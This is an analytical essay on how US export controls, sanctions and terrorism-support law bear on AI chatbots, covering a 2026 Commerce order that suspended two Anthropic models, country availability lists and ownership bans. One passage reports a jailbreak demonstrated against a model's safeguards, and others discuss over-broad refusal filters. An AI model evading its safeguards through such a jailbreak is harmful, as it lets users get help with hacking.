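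Suppose an engineer abroad asks an American chatbot how to carry out one step of a manufacturing process, and the United States restricts the export of that know-how to her country. If a textbook that anyone can buy explains the step, the chatbot may explain it too, and may translate or simplify the textbook's explanation, because the company that runs the chatbot needs no export licence to pass on published information.

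Now suppose that no public source explains how to make the step work reliably, and the model works it out by combining several research papers and inferring what they leave out. The exclusion for published information may not apply to that answer. If the answer is necessary for producing a controlled item, the company may have exported technology without a licence. Giving the same answer to an American citizen in Ohio would not be an export, but giving it to the engineer's compatriot in the next office could be a deemed export.

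The company could argue in its defence that all the information was public and that the model only did what a competent reader of the papers would do. That argument is good if the model only collected facts, but it gets weaker the more the model added. The company could also cite the 2009 opinion and argue that the engineer created the technology herself with a rented tool. But the chatbot supplied much of the expertise, while the cloud provider in 2009 supplied only computing power.

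In practice, a company often cannot tell which case it is dealing with, because it would have to know whether the answer has been published, whether the Commerce Department controls the information and what the user's nationality is. Civil penalties generally apply whether or not the company knew of the violation. A cautious company may therefore refuse the whole subject, including material found in textbooks.

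The exclusion also covers most published software, so a developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download has a good argument that the weights are outside the regulations. *Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have invoked the exclusion too, because its software circulated widely. That argument seems weaker, since Anthropic had let the public use its model but had kept the weights private.

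### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse, such as using the model to help with hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it to a smaller group.

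On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either of two models, including deemed exports, "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic did not comply. This was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, in private and without public consultation. Commerce had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

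Lutnick gave two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Yet the order applied to foreign nationals of every country, wherever they were, including a nurse in Toronto and Anthropic's own foreign researchers in California.

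Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, because an internet address shows only roughly where someone is. The company therefore switched off both models for everybody, including the Americans whom the order did not cover, and left its older models running. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the recalled product as one deployed to hundreds of millions of people. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that companies and public bodies in allied countries got no notice and had no remedy under their contracts.

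Two weeks later, Lutnick relaxed the order. His letter of June 26 allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not cover Fable 5, so the public still had neither model.

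On June 30 Lutnick announced that he had withdrawn the June 12 controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that exports and deemed exports of the models no longer needed a licence. With the controls lifted, Anthropic brought the models back online around July 1.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Lutnick's official reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Rozenshtein reports a more specific account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. He said this made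 a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) also blamed the company's response.

Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work and security staff used them for it every day. It also argued that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block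 unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create a transparent process for this.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts how dangerous the jailbreak was. The government's case would be more credible if it had tested comparable models in the same way. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict those models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. But a small flaw in a very capable model may deserve a stronger response than the same flaw in a weaker one. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 concerned the vulnerabilities in the demonstration, and the demonstration may not have shown everything the jailbreak made possible.

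### Was the order lawful?

The main problem with the order is that Commerce had to treat using a model as an export, contrary to its own earlier advice. Mayer Brown also points out that Lutnick did not identify in his letter any controlled item that the models were necessary for developing, producing or using. Without such an item, it is hard to see how the models met the definition of technology.

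Both legal grounds had problems. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on that basis "without precedent". The section on emerging technologies includes a process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). His reading of the law is at least arguable, because Lutnick had cited the power to impose interim controls, which would be of little use if they had to wait for a long review.

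Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Its main claim was that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers statute, IEEPA (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were exempt as informational materials. This argument was probably weaker, because that exemption limits the president's powers under IEEPA, and Lutnick had relied on the export control statute, which has no such exemption.

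Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion's lawyer complained that an agency could still shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". She had a point, because Commerce could use the same theory again. The case ended without a ruling, and Lutnick lifted the order after a new risk assessment without conceding that it was unlawful.

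The First Amendment might limit such orders even if the export statute allows them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argued before the dispute that the Constitution probably protects text that people create with a model but not the model's weights. They would treat a licensing scheme for online access as a prior restraint, an official restriction on speech before it happens. They expect courts to accept it if it has proper procedural safeguards, but think Congress would first have to authorise it. On that analysis, an immediate order to one company, with no hearing, would be harder to defend than a published licensing system.

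The closest case is Daniel Bernstein's challenge in the 1990s to export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written as an academic. A district court agreed that the software was a form of speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. But the case never produced a binding precedent, and its reasoning mostly concerns a scholar who wants to publish his own code. It is less helpful than it might seem to a developer that wants to release its model's weights, because weights are numbers that people rarely read. A customer who wants to use someone else's model is even further from Bernstein's position.

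### GPT-5.6 and release by request

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's partial exemption, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners. It said the government had asked it to start with a limited release and knew who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

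Commerce had not sent OpenAI a public order like Anthropic's, and the June 2 executive order on advanced AI had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement was voluntary "in name only" because OpenAI could see what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The timing supports that view, although OpenAI may also have had other reasons to want good relations with the government. If the argument is right, the order to Anthropic affected access to a model it did not mention. Users shut out of GPT-5.6 would have had difficulty challenging the decision, because neither they nor OpenAI had received an order that a court could review.

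### What Congress has and has not changed

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department require licences when a foreign person uses a controlled item remotely over a network, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The department's critics say it lacks this power now. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. On June 25, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

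Critics of the Anthropic order cite the bill as evidence that Commerce has no such power now. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). This evidence is helpful but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove a doubt. Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said only that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. The views of one chamber in 2026 are also weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

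Most of the debate was about Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The bill's wording is much broader, and a model on an American server could well count as an item. The House text also covers access on a "negligent" basis, so a company that checked its customers carelessly might be liable. Commerce would still have to write rules on which items need a licence and for whom.

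In November 2026 Commerce dealt with the rented chips another way, through an interim rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because the rule controls the chips according to how a data centre uses them, Commerce did not have to claim that remote use is an export. The rule therefore leaves the legal status of a foreigner's conversation with a chatbot much as it was in June.

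### Was the target the users or the answers?

Formally, the June order limited who could use the models, not which subjects they could discuss. Because only the user's nationality mattered, an American citizen could lawfully have asked Fable 5 to find flaws in a program, while a Canadian could not have asked it even for a recipe.

But officials issued the order because of what the models might produce. They acted after seeing a jailbreak, and by Sacks's account they had first asked Anthropic to repair its safeguards. Mayer Brown therefore offers a narrow reading, that Commerce was trying to address the models' ability to help hackers and was not claiming power over AI models in general. How Lutnick lifted the order partly supports this reading. He cited the risk of diversion both times, and on June 26 he found that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department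 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

But concern about outputs does not explain everything, since Mythos 5 came back first and had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government was evidently willing to let organisations it trusted have the more dangerous answers while the public went without the safer version. It wanted to keep certain answers from certain people, but the law it used let it specify the people much more easily than the answers. As Rozenshtein observes, a ban on all foreign access makes sense only if the company's filters do not work, because working filters would leave no security reason to cut off the nurse in Toronto.

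The order could still affect what models say, because a company that may lose its whole market over one jailbreak has a strong reason to widen its filters, even though wider filters also block harmless questions. Anthropic had already acknowledged many users' complaints that Fable's safeguards were too broad. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish the technical thresholds that concern it, using a category that the regulations reserve for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which capabilities require a licence, and would have less reason to make their models refuse requests as a precaution.

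## Who is shut out of AI models, and does the law require it?

US sanctions largely explain why American AI companies stay out of Iran, Cuba and North Korea. They only partly explain the exclusion of Russia, and they don't explain the exclusion of China, Afghanistan or, since 2025, Syria. Companies that stay out of these four countries have mostly chosen to do so, though the Chinese government also blocks American chatbots.

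### The country lists

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish lists of the places they serve. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* warns that the company may suspend people who use the service anywhere else. OpenAI has a similar list for its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI does not publish a list of excluded countries, so someone in Syria or Russia can see that their country is missing from the supported lists but cannot tell from them why.

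Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* is also a plain list of names. Google lists the countries where its developer tools, AI Studio and the Gemini API, are available. It suggests that developers elsewhere try its Vertex AI cloud service, so Google may still offer something in a country that is not on the list. Microsoft offers its Copilot assistant in more than 170 markets. It excludes China (but not Hong Kong) and "embargoed markets", which it does not name.

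The table compares the OpenAI and Google lists as of June 2026, the Anthropic list as of April 2026 and Microsoft's statement of September 2026.

| Country | US sanctions | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lists | Microsoft Copilot | Why companies exclude it | Local government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Comprehensive | On none | Presumably excluded as embargoed | Legal ban, though a licence may permit some AI services | Filters the internet heavily and has shut it down |
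| Cuba | Comprehensive | On none | Presumably excluded as embargoed | Legal ban, with permission for some internet services | Blocks some news sites |
| North Korea | Comprehensive | On none | Presumably excluded as embargoed | Legal ban | Keeps nearly everyone off the global internet |
| Syria | Named persons only, since mid-2025 | On none, but Gemini reportedly opened in September 2026 | Unclear | Company choice | Wants the services to return |
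| Russia | Broad, but not comprehensive | On none | Not named | Mostly company choice | Blocks many foreign platforms |
| China | Named persons, plus export controls | On none | Excluded | Company choice | Blocks ChatGPT and other American chatbots |
| Afghanistan | Named persons, including the Taliban | On OpenAI's only | Not named | Choice of Anthropic and Google | Cut off the internet nationwide for about two days in 2025 |

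Afghanistan is the clearest evidence of company choice, because OpenAI serves it while Anthropic and Google, under the same US law, do not. The Taliban are blocked under US sanctions, but OFAC issued a general licence in February 2022 that permits most dealings with the country. Of the three companies, only Google included Venezuela in its list of supported countries. OpenAI and Google listed Yemen and Ethiopia, but Anthropic listed neither.

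A company may leave a country out for ordinary commercial reasons. When Anthropic extended Claude to 95 countries in 2023, it left out Canada, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries*. Google's Bard chatbot, the forerunner of Gemini, was not available there either, though Canada was not under sanctions. Privacy rules, payment systems or a shortage of support staff can delay a launch.

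Even a comprehensive US ban may not cover everything an AI company offers. General License D-2 and the regulation that followed it may allow some AI services in Iran, and in May 2024 OFAC widened a similar permission for Cuba to include e-learning and automated translation. An American company that serves nobody in Cuba is therefore probably restricting access somewhat more than the law requires. US law allows AI companies to offer much less in North Korea.

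Russia is harder to classify. OFAC forbids certain IT and cloud services there, mainly those for business management and industrial design software. It has also blocked many of Russia's largest banks, which makes it hard to collect payment. These measures do not ban answering a Russian schoolchild's questions. The United States does comprehensively sanction Crimea and the parts of Donetsk and Luhansk that Russia claims as separate republics, which probably explains why OpenAI lists Ukraine "with certain exceptions".

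An American company that wanted customers in China would face two obstacles. The Chinese government blocks foreign chatbots, and since August 2023 it has regulated generative AI services offered to the public in China, many of which must register with the authorities. In July 2024, OpenAI itself also began blocking API traffic from China.

### Syria after the sanctions

Syria is a useful test because the sanctions on it ended, but AI companies could still leave it off their lists of supported countries. If only sanctions had kept the companies out, they should have started offering their services there soon afterward.

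On May 23, 2025, five months after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad, the Treasury issued General License 25. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the licence effectively let technology companies serve Syrians. President Trump then ended the main Syria sanctions programme, effective July 1. Assad and some of his associates remained blocked, but ordinary Syrians no longer faced a comprehensive ban.

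Export controls eased a little later. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on September 2, 2025 created a licence exception called Syria Peace and Prosperity and widened others, including one for consumer communication devices, according to The New Arab's *Apple products, App Store return to Syria amid US sanctions easing* (2025). Most Apple products were in low-sensitivity export classes, and by September 25 Syrians could use the App Store directly. Apple still warned customers that Syria was on the list of state sponsors of terrorism and that the company could not deal with prohibited users.

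The United States removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism on August 24, 2026. The Syrian government called the listing the last major obstacle to investment, according to The Straits Times' *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list, lifting major investment obstacle* (2026). Hadawe (2026) reported in *US Treasury formally removes Syria from state sponsors of terrorism regulations* that OFAC changed its terrorism-sponsor regulations the same day. Iran, Cuba and North Korea remained on the list, according to Watkins's *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor designation after 47 years* (2026).

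Next, on September 9, the Syrian communications ministry announced that people could use Google's Gemini directly, according to *Google Gemini now directly accessible in Syria without VPN* (Deeb, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. The Jerusalem Post's *Microsoft Store returns to Syria amid easing limits* reports that some Syrians had regained access to the Microsoft Store in the preceding days, but others were still blocked and Microsoft had not explained the change.

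| Service | Position in Syria | Time since General License 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | Open by September 25, 2025 | 4 months |
| Google Gemini | Open by September 9, 2026 | 15½ months |
| Microsoft Store | Partly open by September 9, 2026 | 15½ months |
| Microsoft Copilot | No announced return | |
| ChatGPT | Not on the June 2026 list | More than 12 months without a listing |
| Claude | Not on the April 2026 list | More than 10 months without a listing |

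OpenAI or Anthropic may have added Syria since those dates. But by August 2026, users of OpenAI's forum had complained in *OpenAI availability in Syria* that the company was still blocking developers there. People who did not appear to speak for OpenAI suggested in reply that it might have compliance or infrastructure concerns.

Gemini opened sixteen days after Syria left the terrorism list, which suggests that Google had been waiting for the removal. The listing's restrictions included limits on defence exports, some dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and certain financial dealings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US removes Syria from state sponsors of terrorism list*. But a chatbot that helps a student in Aleppo with her homework has little to do with any of those, and Apple had returned while the listing was still in force. For most of the fifteen months, caution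 probably kept Gemini out more than any clear prohibition did.

The series of legal changes probably contributed to Syria's exclusion. In December 2025 Congress repealed the Caesar Act, which threatened sanctions on foreigners who did certain business with Syria. In *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, a Syrian user wrongly told OpenAI that the embargo, a separate measure, had ended that month. A company lawyer had to follow the same licences, orders, rules and repeals, but could avoid the question by leaving Syria off the list.

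EFF had predicted the delay in 2025, warning that large technology companies tend to respond slowly when sanctions are lifted and to do more than the law requires to avoid liability. On October 12, 2026, after the terrorism listing had ended, Syria's communications minister was still discussing with a Dell executive the legal and procedural obstacles to technology companies' return, Albasha (2026) reported for the state news agency in *الوزير هيكل يبحث مع "ديل تكنولوجيز" تطوير مراكز البيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي*.

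### Companies with blocked owners

A business in a supported country can still be off limits because of who owns it. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule also covers indirect ownership, and it applies separately to each company in an ownership chain.

Suppose a sanctioned businessman owns 60 percent of a holding company in Moscow. The holding company owns 50 percent of a trading firm in Cyprus, which owns 50 percent of a software studio in Dubai. The studio wants a business account with an American AI company.

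1. The holding company is blocked, because a blocked person owns at least half of it.
2. The trading firm is blocked, because the holding company is now a blocked person and owns half of it.
3. The studio is blocked for the same reason, so the AI company must refuse the account.

Multiplying the three stakes gives the businessman an economic interest of only 15 percent in the studio, but OFAC does not calculate ownership this way. If he held 45 percent of the holding company instead, and no other owner were blocked, the rule would block none of the three companies, even though his interest in the studio would have fallen only to about 11 percent.

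The rule also depends on ownership, not control. Even if the businessman ran the holding company with his 45 percent stake, the rule would not block it, although OFAC urges caution in such cases and could add the company to its list by name. An AI company can investigate a large customer's owners, but it can hardly do so for every small firm that signs up with a credit card.

### Anthropic's ownership ban

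On September 4, 2025, Anthropic introduced its own, broader ownership test. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations subject to control from places where it does not offer its products, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that the ban covers Chinese companies' overseas operations.

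Anthropic's rule resembles OFAC's mostly in its ownership threshold. OFAC asks whether the owner is a blocked person, while Anthropic asks where the owner has its headquarters. Anthropic will not serve a design firm in Singapore owned by a furniture maker in Shenzhen, even if no blocked person is involved and OFAC has no objection to the firm. The ban applies only to organisations, so it does not affect a Chinese engineer who lives in Paris and has a personal account.

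The thresholds also differ slightly. OFAC's rule blocks a joint venture that is exactly half owned by a blocked person. Anthropic's numerical test would not cover one that is exactly half owned by a Shenzhen company, although Anthropic could still decide that the venture was under Chinese control.

Anthropic justified the ban partly by pointing to Chinese law, which can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It argued that a subsidiary abroad would find such pressure hard to resist. It also feared that its models would end up serving foreign militaries, and that Chinese developers would use distillation to catch up with American companies. Chinese firms, it said, had been using foreign subsidiaries to reach its services despite the existing regional limits. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost the company low hundreds of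 millions of dollars in revenue.

Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that autumn, wrote that he strongly disagreed with its "anti-China statements" and that the disagreement accounted for about 40 percent of his decision to leave. He objected more to how Anthropic described China than to the ownership threshold.

The threshold applies equally to the furniture maker's subsidiary and a military contractor's, yet it may miss a start-up in which Chinese investors hold 40 percent and have real influence. It also covers owners from all "unsupported regions", which goes beyond Anthropic's reasons for it. Ethiopia was not on Claude's April 2026 list of supported countries, so an Ethiopian company's Kenyan subsidiary would be barred too, though nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic was worried about Ethiopia.

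A rule based on ownership also works best against companies that are honest about their owners. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories had used Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic could fairly reply that it can rarely see what a customer does with a model's answers, so ownership is one of the few warning signs it can check in advance. That defence is reasonable for a subsidiary of an AI laboratory or an arms maker, but much weaker for the furniture company. Anthropic also said it wanted to help American technology compete, so the ban served its commercial interests as well as security.

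### How companies decide where a user is

A company can estimate where a user is by looking up their internet address in commercial databases, which record the network that holds each address and where that network operates. It can also check a phone number's country code, the country that issued a payment card, or an identity document. Each check measures something slightly different from the legal test. The Iran sanctions, for example, generally apply to people who are in Iran or ordinarily live there, not to every Iranian citizen abroad.

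Travellers are the most obvious people to be blocked by mistake. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* acknowledges that customers from supported countries may have trouble logging in while they are away, and even after they return home if their device went online in an unsupported country. Customers who lose access altogether may need to ask OpenAI's support staff to cancel their subscription.

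Emigrants have a more lasting problem, because their documents and bank accounts may still come from the country they left. Claude's users must be physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one, according to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. A Syrian refugee who had just reached Berlin and still used her Syrian number would meet only the first condition. When a customer's card fails, Anthropic also tells them to check that the billing address is in a supported billing location, and OpenAI blocks people who use a payment method from an unsupported country.

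Identity checks can make this worse. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations that wanted some of its advanced models to verify themselves with a government-issued ID from a country its API supports. An Iranian engineer living in Germany might pass with a German residence permit but would fail if she had only an Iranian passport, even though US sanctions do not forbid OpenAI to serve her there.

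Name screening also produces false matches, because thousands of people may share a name with someone on the SDN List. A bank usually resolves a false match by comparing birth dates and addresses. An AI company that collects only an email address and a card number has less to compare, and it may have little reason to spend an employee's time checking a match for a $20 subscription.

Sometimes a software error shuts out a user in a supported country. In *Persistent Redirect in US (Supported Region)*, a developer in the United States complained that Google AI Studio kept redirecting them to its page of available regions, on several devices and networks. One complaint doesn't show how common such errors are, and none of the companies publishes an error rate.

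### When a person is on the list

An individual listing applies wherever the person is, so it can cut off someone who lives in The Hague, has a Dutch phone number and would pass every location check.

The clearest examples are officials of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider after Washington sanctioned him that February. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself, but acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected from its services. The distinction makes legal sense because the sanctions blocked Khan, not the court.

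By the end of 2025, the United States had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, told *Le Monde* that American companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. He also booked a hotel in France through Expedia, which cancelled the reservation within hours. The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost told the Associated Press that she had lost access to her credit cards, that e-books she had bought had vanished from her device and that Amazon's Alexa had stopped responding to her.

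US law forbids American companies to provide most services to these judges, so many of the closures were compulsory. It is less clear that the law required removing e-books. Congress exempted published books through the Berman Amendment, so a company that removes one has probably done more than the law requires, unless it treated the library as part of an account it had to close. An AI company would have a weaker claim to the exemption, because it much less clearly covers a chatbot's answers. The company would probably close a listed judge's account even if she used it only for harmless tasks such as translating recipes.

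In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. The court had lost only some individuals' accounts, but it evidently did not want to depend on a supplier that a future US order could force to stop serving it.

### What excluded users do instead

People who cannot use American models often use Chinese ones. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose free chatbot and open-weight models became popular in 2025. Estimates published by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute in January 2026 put its market share at 89 percent in China, 56 in Belarus, 49 in Cuba, 43 in Russia, 25 in Iran and 23 in Syria, but very low in most Western countries.

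Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and estimated these shares from indirect data, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The pattern is still notable because all six countries were missing from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lists in the first half of 2026. The Syrian figure is especially awkward for American companies because US law already allowed them to compete there by then.

Besides exclusion, price and marketing by Chinese partners probably contribute to DeepSeek's popularity. DeepSeek is free, and the institute found that it was also unusually popular in Africa, where ChatGPT is widely available. A better test of exclusion's effect would compare DeepSeek's share in Syria before and after Gemini became available there in September 2026.

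Chinese developers have treated American restrictions as a chance to win customers. When OpenAI announced its API block on China in June 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered to help OpenAI's customers move to their models. When Anthropic announced its ownership ban, Zhipu made a similar offer to Claude users, with free use and a lower price. These offers don't show how many customers moved or whether they found the replacements as good.

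Open-weight models are harder to withhold than chatbots because users can run their own copies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could not lawfully have sold an account to T-Bank, a Russian bank that OFAC has blocked. But the bank could still get Qwen3, a capable open-weight model from Alibaba, and adapted it to Russian to build T-pro 2.0. Individual Russians also have domestic chatbots such as Yandex's Alice and Sber's GigaChat.

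A bank with its own engineers can therefore replace an American model fairly easily, though perhaps with a weaker one. A schoolteacher in Havana who wants help planning lessons depends on whichever finished service is open to her. Microsoft estimated that a Chinese service had taken about half of the Cuban market.

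## When could answering a question count as material support for terrorism?

In the United States, a company could commit a serious crime by giving advice about peaceful activities to a group on the Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) list if it knew who was asking, but it is very unlikely to commit one by giving the same advice to a student. The crime depends mainly on who receives the help and what the company knows about them, which is hard to judge when no human has read the conversation.

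### The two offences

Congress passed section 2339A of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* in 1994 and section 2339B in 1996. Both punish people who provide "material support or resources", which the code defines as any property or service, including money, lodging, false documents, weapons, communications equipment, training and expert advice. The only exceptions are medicine and religious materials. The 1994 version instead exempted humanitarian assistance to people not directly involved in the crimes, but Congress replaced that exception with the current ones in 1996.

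To convict someone under section 2339A, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant provided support or disguised its source, knowing or intending that it would help someone prepare or commit one of a long list of violent crimes. The recipient need not belong to any group. Suppose a man acting alone tells a chatbot that he is going to bring down an airliner and asks for help with the explosives. If an employee reads this and lets the model keep helping him, section 2339A could apply.

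Section 2339B covers support for foreign terrorist organizations (FTOs). The prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly provided support to the group, and knew either that it was on the FTO list or that it engaged in terrorism. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant wanted to help with violence or knew what the group would do with the support.

| | Section 2339A | Section 2339B |
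|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Anyone | An FTO |
| What the provider must know | That the support will help with a listed violent crime, or the provider must intend this | That the group is on the FTO list or engages in terrorism |
| Can peaceful advice be a crime? | Only if the provider knows or intends that it will help with such a crime | Yes |
| Maximum sentence | 15 years; life if someone dies as a result | 20 years; life if someone dies as a result |

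Section 2339B covers only groups on the FTO list, which omits some groups that the US government calls terrorist. The Taliban, for example, were not on the list as of September 2026, so advising them was mainly a matter of sanctions law.

The offence can also apply to foreign companies. Under the U.S. Code, American courts have jurisdiction if the offence affects American commerce or if the offender is later found in the United States. In theory, a prosecutor could charge the head of a French AI company who knowingly let an FTO use its model and then flew to New York.

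The Secretary of State can approve training or expert advice for a foreign terrorist organization if the Attorney General agrees, but may not approve support that the group could use to carry out terrorist activity. A charity planning a year of peace talks might apply for this approval, but the process is of little use to a company whose model has to answer in a few seconds.

### A specific skill or general knowledge

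Congress added "expert advice or assistance" to the list of forbidden support in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. In 2004 it defined the terms that matter most for a chatbot. "Training" means teaching "designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". "Expert advice or assistance" means help "derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge".

Explaining what the United Nations does conveys general knowledge, while teaching someone to write a complaint that a UN committee will accept imparts a specific skill. The lesson probably also counts as expert advice because it draws on knowledge of the committee's procedures. Both are about the United Nations, so a filter that searches for that name cannot distinguish them.

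A single chat can easily move from general information to expert assistance. A user might ask what the Human Rights Council is, then who may write to it, and then ask the model to turn some notes into a petition. If the model writes the petition itself, it is providing expert assistance, though not really training anyone.

The two definitions may also protect a company less than they appear to, because material support includes any "service". A prosecutor could argue that an account is a service to an FTO even if the group only uses it to ask about geography. A company could reply that Congress would not have excluded general knowledge from "training" if providing the same lesson were still a crime as a "service". That reading is sensible, but a company would be taking a large risk by relying on it to keep an FTO as a customer.

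### Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project

The Supreme Court considered peaceful advice to terrorist groups in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Chesney notes in *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder* that the Court had said little about the criminal law of terrorism between September 11 and that case.

The Humanitarian Law Project and its fellow plaintiffs wanted to teach two groups on the FTO list to settle disputes peacefully and to petition bodies such as the United Nations. The groups were the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had fought the Turkish state for decades, and the Tamil Tigers, who had fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka. The plaintiffs feared prosecution for this work and argued that the First Amendment protected them.

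The plaintiffs lost by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court held that the government may forbid non-violent support for terrorist organisations, including legal services and advice. Chief Justice John Roberts also rejected the argument that the statute was too vague for the plaintiffs to know what it covered. He wrote that a reasonable person would recognise that showing the PKK how to seek relief from the UN involves specialised knowledge.

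Roberts accepted that the law restricted speech and that the government therefore had to meet a demanding standard. He held that the government had met it because help with a group's lawful work can strengthen the whole organisation. Elena Kagan, who argued the case for the government, had said that people who help Hezbollah build homes also help it build bombs. Roberts added that a group might use peace talks to buy time, that a successful petition might bring it money, and that working with respected outsiders could make it look legitimate. He deferred heavily to Congress and the executive on these points because they concerned national security and foreign affairs.

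The ruling leaves people free to speak independently. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Upholds Law Banning Even Peaceful Support for Terrorist Groups* quotes Roberts as saying that the Court "in no way" suggested that the government could regulate independent speech, even speech that benefits an FTO. He read the statute to forbid a service *to* a group, which requires some connection with it. An American may therefore praise the PKK or campaign for its goals on her own, though Britain punishes some speech of this kind. Under the statute, people who act entirely independently of a group also cannot be prosecuted for supplying it with "personnel", meaning themselves or others to work under its direction.

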